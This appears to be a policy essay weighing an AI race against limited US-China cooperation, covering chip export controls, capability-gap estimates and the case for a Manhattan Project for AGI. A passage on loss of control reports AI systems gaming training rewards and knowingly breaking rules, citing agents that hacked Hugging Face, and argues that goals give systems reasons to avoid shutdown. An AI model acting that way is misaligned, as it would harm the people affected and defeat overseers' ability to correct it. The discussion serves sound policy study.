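# Race or Limited Cooperation: How the United States Should Treat China on AI

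## What the dispute is about

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and executives describe the two countries' relationship as a race that one side will win and the other will lose. They therefore argue for measures such as limits on selling advanced chips to China (export controls), a government crash programme to build powerful AI first, and light regulation of American companies. Critics reply that this description is partly false and that governments make the technology more dangerous by acting on it. Many of them propose limited cooperation, in which the two governments would reach agreements on a few specific risks, above all biological weapons, while remaining rivals in everything else.

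In November 2026 Washington pursued both competition and cooperation with China on AI within days. On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same day President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for their third meeting of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails"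 on AI. Nobody explained what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. He also insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, and that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Whether he was right about the pledge depends on what people mean by "race" and "cooperation".

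Both camps use the same technical vocabulary. Compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, while superintelligence would be far more capable than humans. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

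The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI in general. After the September summit, the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An American official who speaks of SI therefore usually means AI in general, including the software that armed forces already use.

### Four claims inside the word "race"

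Someone who calls AI development a race may be making any of four claims: that there is a finish line, that the first to cross it gains lasting power, that China is competing, and that slowing down means losing. People tend to make these claims together, but a person can accept one and reject another.

People usually place the finish line at AGI or superintelligence. A more exact definition is the point where AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. Until then, human researchers limit the pace of progress. After that, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues explain in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the pace would depend on the best available AI systems, each generation of which would help build the next. Many people expect no such threshold. In their view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a large share of human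 tasks, speeds up growth and perhaps concentrates wealth, but gives no state the means to overpower all the others. Someone who holds this view may badly want American companies to outsell Chinese ones, but would see that contest as having no end point, like competition in cars or pharmaceuticals.

The claim about lasting power rests on an argument that Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI automates AI research, even a small lead grows, because the better system also improves faster. The leader then uses its systems for military research and develops, for instance, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and very large swarms of coordinated drones. The leader eventually gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and forcibly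 stop their AI programmes.

Each step in the dominance doctrine's argument can fail. Rivals may copy or steal what the leader has learned, and research may run short of chips or energy, although proponents answer that AI would help to relieve those shortages too. The argument also depends on the winner controlling what it has built. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think that nobody is on course to keep a superintelligence under control. They therefore think that a country that wins the race would lose along with everyone else.

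Whether China is racing to build superintelligence depends on what its government intends and funds, and the evidence on this is disputed. Chinese companies plainly build strong models. But a country can compete hard in selling and applying AI without aiming at superintelligence, so only one of the two countries may be racing to build it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down without losing to China, but only by as much as their lead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

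The claim also assumes that the other side would carry on at full speed. If each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down will not hold unless it can be enforced. If each prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same, they are in an assurance game, or stag hunt. The obstacle is then mistrust, which better information about the rival can remove.

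Objections to the vocabulary of a race go back to at least 2018, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that such talk is risky even where no race exists, because it crowds out careful deliberation and may start a real one. A real race, they argued, would tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and victory would concentrate power in the winner's hands. Justin Sherman's *Reframing the U.S.-China AI "Arms Race"* (2019), written for the think tank New America, focused more on the facts. Sherman argued that AI is many technologies rather than a single weapon, and that the American and Chinese AI sectors were too entangled for a winner-take-all contest, though he still thought the competition mattered. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that it is plausible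 that AI will at some point allow the leader to hold its advantage indefinitely.

### Three degrees of cooperation

"Cooperation", like "race", is a loose word. In its weakest sense, it means that the two governments tell each other about accidents, explain what they are doing, or keep a line open for emergencies, as they agreed to do in September 2026 with a channel for serious AI incidents. Arms control specialists call such a step a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk that one side misreads the other but doesn't limit any weapons or models.

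Joint work on named risks goes further. Both governments act against a shared danger, for example by making their companies stop AI models from helping design pathogens, while each side otherwise continues developing AI as fast as it can. The pledge that Bessent described belongs in this category because it concerns how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to train any model they like. Trump's "joint guardrails" have not been defined, so they could fall under any of the three degrees.

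The most demanding degree of cooperation is a mutual limit on AI development, such as a pause or a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model. Both sides would give up speed, and one that trained in secret could take the lead. A government would gain far less by misusing a hotline. A limit on development therefore depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Joint work on named risks falls between a hotline and a limit on development, and parts of it are also hard to verify. For example, a foreign observer can hardly tell whether a human officer or a program approved a strike.

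A person who believes all four claims about the race can still favour talking, and most joint work on named risks, because neither requires slowing down. Only mutual limits conflict with the belief that slowing down means losing, and only if the rival would refuse to slow down or would cheat. Washington's two policies of November 2026 are therefore consistent in principle. The chip rule protects a lead, and the pledge on military decisions addresses a danger that exists whoever leads. The two policies may still conflict in practice if Beijing decides that a government trying to hold it back is a poor partner for joint work.

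### How large the American lead is

The size of the American lead matters to both camps because it determines how much the United States would risk by slowing down. The most detailed public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

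CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where statisticians infer the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds of solving a task more than tenfold. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's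 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed, GLM-5.2, was somewhat closer. The Beijing company Z.ai released it as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Going by release dates, it lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber tasks. In July 2026, CAISI's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The two institutes also jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide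 margin*.

Another widely used figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure compares two ways of releasing a model, and it can stand in for a comparison of the United States and China only because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

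By late November the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, though the firm had recently changed its method in ways that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also mentions a forecast of a nine-month gap, which assumes that American companies succeed in stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

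A lag in months measures how long ago the best American model performed as well as a given Chinese model does now, not how far the Chinese model is from the present frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched an American model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already scored 60. The lag also doesn't predict how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on the compute they can get and what they can learn from American models. New releases also change the lag abruptly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). CAISI's estimate of eight months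 covers only publicly released models, so it excludes whatever either country's laboratories keep to themselves.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI found a gap of eight months using tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because developers can select, or train towards, the public tests on which their models look best. According to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

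Percentages are even harder to interpret. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. An average over many such easy tests as the mathematics set will show near-parity whatever the lag in months.

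All these figures leave out much of what people count as part of the race. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, lists talent, electricity, data and the spread of AI through the economy as areas in which Americans fear a Chinese advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian answers that industry consumes almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot make up for missing chips. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead and could then slow down. None of them could say clearly how far ahead would be enough. Without such a threshold, people can use a lag of either four or nine months as a reason to keep going.

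## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

People who place the finish line at AGI think a lead is large enough if it gets the United States there first. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) turned that view into a proposal. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American security, and all twelve members voted for the report.

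### What the Commission proposed

The commissioners proposed something closer to a procurement programme than the secret state laboratory the name suggests. They asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. The recommendation specifies no sum or deadline and attaches no safety conditions to the money.

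The commissioners defined AGI more strictly than many people do, as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched capable people would add to a country's workforce, but one that surpassed everyone at every task would be close to superintelligence, where the hope of lasting dominance and the fear of losing control are both greatest.

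The recommendation appears in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter on technology in general by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. It describes the two countries as "neck-and-neck" overall but finds the United States ahead in AI models and total computing power. The chapter's abstract and key findings do not mention AGI.

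Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, had made an economic case at a hearing in February 2024. He said that China has four times as many people as the United States, so if it matched American technology it would have four times the output and a bigger military. "Parity means the West is losing," he concluded, in remarks published by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. By this reasoning, the United States needs a permanent lead in technology whether or not anyone builds AGI. AGI might even weaken the argument, because a country's output would then depend less on its population and more on how many AI systems it can run.

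As a precaution, Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This is sensible advice about being prepared, but it makes the case for racing very hard to refute, because a lack of evidence that China is racing no longer counts against it. A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

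### The argument for getting there first

The fullest reconstruction of the case for racing comes from two philosophers who reject it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four premises:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, because AGI could automate most labour and speed up research, and economic superiority then becomes military superiority.
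- A country's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
- At least one rival is already racing to AGI or is likely to start.

A government that accepts all four has reason to avoid anything that slows its own developers, and to try to slow its competitors.

China's system of government matters most to the third premise. An authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections in other countries and make its control over their populations permanent, because nobody could resist it. The argument doesn't depend on China being authoritarian, since any hostile state with that much power would threaten everyone else. But many supporters of the argument also believe that an American victory would be better for the whole world, because democracies are less likely to abuse such power.

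Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the view most starkly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts his response to safety concerns. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by putting extra work into alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) when AI was improving itself fastest. He added that Washington could then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime.

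Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a more democratic world depends on democracies building powerful AI before authoritarian states do. But his essay was more hopeful and dealt mainly with the good AI could do, such as curing diseases and speeding up economic growth. These benefits are a reason to move quickly even without a rival, because people gain more from a cure the sooner it arrives. Aschenbrenner wrote mainly about what the free world would lose by coming second. The two were closer on safety, and by September 2026 Amodei was urging developers to start giving up some of their lead to improve it.

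Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down would do little for safety. Researchers who study weak models often cannot tell whether their findings hold for stronger ones, and strong models may eventually do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people oversee other AI systems. If safety research depends this heavily on the most capable models, slowing their development would also slow the research needed to make them safe.

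### What the government adopted

The Trump administration has embraced the race but has not, so far, adopted the proposed crash programme. On taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, called its safeguards "onerous", and ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House published that plan in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

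Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless found relatively little government investment in frontier AI in 2025. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They added that the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, which was hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of racing.

The idea of a race had more influence on the debate about regulation. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, collects the evidence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise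 lose to China. Companies made the same case in submissions to the government. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state rules could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

According to Abiri, both parties agree that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they disagree about regulation. Republicans warn that regulators will go too far, while Democrats mostly reply that well-designed rules can help American companies lead.

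Trump's statements became slightly more open to regulation during the autumn of 2026. In September he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference, called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". In November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he told CBS News that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on them, according to the Financial Express. He still opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said "has no guardrails".

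That last claim is false. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, Chinese providers of generative AI must file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". These rules may do more to control speech than to prevent a catastrophe, but companies still have to comply with them. Abiri also sees something of the American pattern in China. Regulators there dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft rules, which he connects to the wish to give Chinese companies an edge.

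### Whether the rivalry justifies lighter rules

Most critics of deregulation begin by disputing that there is a race. Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether removing safety rules would help win it. He identifies three assumptions behind the claim that it would: extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers substantially, and the speed gained adds more to national security than the lost safeguards take away.

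As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This evidence is weak, since the tests may have been too easy, and CAISI still estimated in May 2026 that Chinese systems lagged by eight months. But eight months is short compared with the ten years for which the House wanted to bar state regulation. A lead of a few months could justify giving up state regulation for that long only if something decisive happened within those months.

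Abiri relies heavily on environmental law to assess how much regulation burdens industry. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. He takes this to mean that good rules often help innovation. The comparison shows that regulation need not cripple an industry, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular testing requirement would delay a particular AI model. The difference between a week's delay and a year's matters a great deal in a contest measured in months.

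He is most persuasive on security. An AI model that helps someone break into computer networks or design a pathogen is dangerous whichever country built it, and an American lead offers no protection against an unsafe American model. Some safety rules would even protect the lead. A law that made companies guard their models against theft, for instance, would take them some time to comply with but deny a rival the quickest way to catch up. The rivalry with China is therefore a poor reason to object to rules in general, though it is a reason to object to particular rules that cause long delays. Randall Schriver, a member of the Commission, seemed relaxed on this point. He told Axios in 2025 that he didn't think the administration was "completely allergic to regulations", and that complacency about China would worry him more.

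### Whether the winner would gain decisive power

A lead of a few months could matter if AGI immediately gave its owner power over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to assume that at some level *N* an AI system can overpower any rival whose systems are at level *N* − 1. But power may depend on how far apart the two sides are. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a very wide lead, and reaching AGI first would achieve little by itself.

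A wide lead is hard to build and keep. If each improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, catching up takes less of both than pushing ahead, and laggards can also distil the leader's models or steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They think AI companies, which observers generally place at level two or three, would need much longer than a few months to reach level four or five. A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might also resort to sabotage.

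Even a clear lead in software might not become military power quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics, which would help to mass-produce them, has progressed comparatively slowly. A country that wanted to dominate China or the United States would also have to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Some analysts fear that AI could help by locating missile submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

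Supporters of racing can answer many of these objections by pointing to an intelligence explosion, the self-reinforcing progress on which the dominance doctrine relies. AI might also strengthen the leader's defences against theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of their objections is conclusive. They add that an intelligence explosion would make the leading systems harder for anyone to control, and that a country has no advantage if it has lost control of its AI.

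A decisive advantage is therefore uncertain but not absurd. Some supporters may feel that even a small chance of Chinese domination justifies a large effort to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to the chance that the race itself ends in disaster.

### The dangers of a race that matters this much

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The more power a country expects to gain by winning, the more its rivals have to fear from its victory, and the more dangerous the race becomes for everyone in it, including the likely winner. Both papers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote draw on this argument.

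War is the clearest example. If Beijing believed that American AGI would soon leave China defenceless, it would have a strong motive to attack first, and Washington would have the same motive if China were ahead. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why neither might attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a large AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. These reasons would be weaker if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either country might take a similar risk to avoid permanent subordination.

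Miscalculation is also more likely with AI than with missiles or aircraft, because nobody can reliably measure AI capabilities. Each government might believe it would win a war. They already have a dispute they could fight over in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Supporters of racing could reply that Beijing probably won't believe in a decisive advantage until it is too late. That reply is awkward for them because they are publicly trying to persuade their own government to believe in it.

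Aschenbrenner worried that a government with superintelligence would be able to coerce and manipulate people well enough to stay in power indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable and note that an American monopoly could equally empower a dictator in the United States. Anyone who trusts democracies with such power has to show that democratic institutions would survive it.

The United States might also lose the race. This risk seems small while American companies lead, but an American state programme could provoke a Chinese one that would not otherwise exist. Rendall and colleagues therefore list being overtaken as a danger of racing, along with war and loss of control.

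Rendall and colleagues think loss of control is the most serious danger because every country would suffer from it. Developers reward AI systems in training for behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some knowingly break rules in the process, they argue, citing the investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They also argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They don't claim that disaster is certain, but they cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey shows how many specialists take the danger seriously, but it can't establish how large the danger is.

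When Axios asked Kuiken whether humans might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront along the way but said most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese. That preference does not help if neither government can control what it builds.

### Whether a lead can buy safety

Aschenbrenner's proposal to "cash in" a lead is the most important answer to this worry, because it offers both victory and caution. A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, makes its prospects easier to judge. The *capability frontier* is the level of the most powerful AI that a developer has built. The *safety range* is the highest level that the developer can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Researchers try to extend the range and to measure both it and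 the frontier. When the frontier is about to leave the range, the developer has to stop, and Carlsmith calls the ability to do so *capability restraint*.

Racing weakens that ability. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and these tests achieve little if nobody is willing to halt a model that fails. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that, other things being equal, researchers would have made less progress by the time AI reached each new level of capability.

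This argument does not quite refute Aschenbrenner. Suppose that racing brings AGI two years earlier and leaves the United States eight months ahead, and that it spends all eight months on safety. It would still have sixteen months less for safety work than if it had not raced. But researchers would spend those eight months working with systems close to AGI, and they might learn more from that than from two extra years with weaker ones. A country that raced could therefore end up safer, provided it recognised the edge of the safety range and stopped there.

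The government might not stop, because it would have to give up its advantage just when superintelligence seemed closest, while China continued its own work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to stop, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also find the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan unclear. China would have to refrain from a preventive attack while the United States reached superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

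Alignment is also only part of what has to go right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe. In one, misaligned AI seizes power. In the others, people use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of shocks causes societies to collapse, or competition leads people to hand over so much to AI that they gradually lose control. Preventing these takes laws, treaties and public debate as well as technical research. Legislatures cannot work several times faster just because AI does, and the secrecy of a race would leave the public less informed about the decisions it had to make.

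A lead could still help, because a government eight months ahead of its rival can accept a two-month delay more easily than one that is level. But to use the lead this way, the government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would make it slow down and who could order the delay. The Commission's recommendation does not provide for either decision.

### If only one side holds back

Defenders of racing reply that every alternative requires the United States to trust China. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". If China will race whatever the United States does, American restraint cannot prevent a dangerous Chinese system, and it makes Chinese domination more likely.

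Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave part of this objection unanswered. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. They also concede that if nations cannot agree to cooperate and AGI does confer a decisive advantage, racing may be one of the few ways to protect national security. But they deny that any opponent is certain to race. They argue that an American crash programme would persuade Chinese leaders to respond, whereas American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. They favour agreements with verification and penalties, so that neither side has to rely on trust. In their view, the two countries could end up in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, though they chose the payoffs themselves to illustrate the argument.

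Even if China is certain to race, the United States faces a difficult choice. Let *d* be the amount by which American racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination, and *c* the amount by which it raises the chance of a catastrophe such as loss of control. Let *D* and *C* be how bad those two outcomes would be. Leaving other benefits aside, racing makes sense only if *d* × *D* is greater than *c* × *C*. Someone who considers the catastrophe twice as bad as Chinese domination should therefore support racing only if each percentage point it adds to the risk of catastrophe lowers the chance of Chinese domination by more than two points. Someone who thinks human extinction is incomparably worse than foreign rule will reject almost any such tradeoff. Nobody has reliable figures for *c* or *d*, which is why people who agree about the Chinese government can disagree completely about racing.

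The fear of losing the lead to China is also a stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against research that makes AI safer, which need not reduce the American advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that solves the alignment problem should share the solution, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A defender of racing might object that better methods of control would also make Chinese systems more useful to the Chinese army. American officials would then have to decide, for each method, whether a more reliable Chinese AI was a greater danger to the United States than an unreliable one.

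## Chip export controls since 2022

The United States' main hard measure has been to limit the chips that Chinese developers can obtain. It has not started the crash programme the Commission proposed. President Biden's administration began the chip controls in October 2022, and Trump's has both loosened and tightened them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. Companies must apply for a licence to send controlled items to China, and the bureau normally refuses licences for the most advanced items.

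### Why chips, and which ones

Chips are easier to control than training methods, which can cross a border in a research paper or with an engineer who changes jobs. Chips have to be made, shipped and installed, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Under the "foreign direct product rule", even a chip made abroad can need an American licence if it is made with American technology. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains that access to compute helps determine how fast AI advances. A government with influence over this supply chain can therefore slow a rival without keeping any idea secret.

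The bureau measures chips by their *total processing performance* (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800.

Under the October 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with the same processing power but slower connections. Slower connections delay the training of large models because developers train them on thousands of chips at once, but good engineers can work around much of the delay.

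A year later the bureau closed that gap. It replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, and the test stops companies from avoiding the limit by linking many small, efficient chips. Since October 2023 a data-centre chip has needed a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just outside both tiers, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

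| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Status for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then available under licence from that summer |
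| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Available in principle since December 2025 |

TPP does not account for memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its customers. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it could read its memory faster than the H100, which made it good for answering users' questions. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

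The controls on chipmaking equipment have a longer-term aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its rules as restricting China's ability to manufacture advanced chips as well as to buy them. The 2022 rule covered tools for making advanced processors and memory, and the 2023 rule added more, apparently to match what Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted. ASML does not sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese factories can still make fairly advanced chips on older machines, but they need more steps and discard more of the chips they make.

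### Two years of reversals

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing requirements to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced chips, and a company that met high security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. The rule also put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

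FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Nvidia's head of government affairs, who complained that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already found in gaming computers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It cited the burden on industry and resentment among countries the rule had placed in a second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce promised a replacement but did not issue one for eighteen months.

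Policy on direct sales to China changed just as abruptly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which amounted to a ban. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20 and more than three times the limit the bureau set in 2022.

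Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Testimony in July 2026 described the exports as "minimal". The Chinese government may be partly responsible, since in 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### The rule of November 2026

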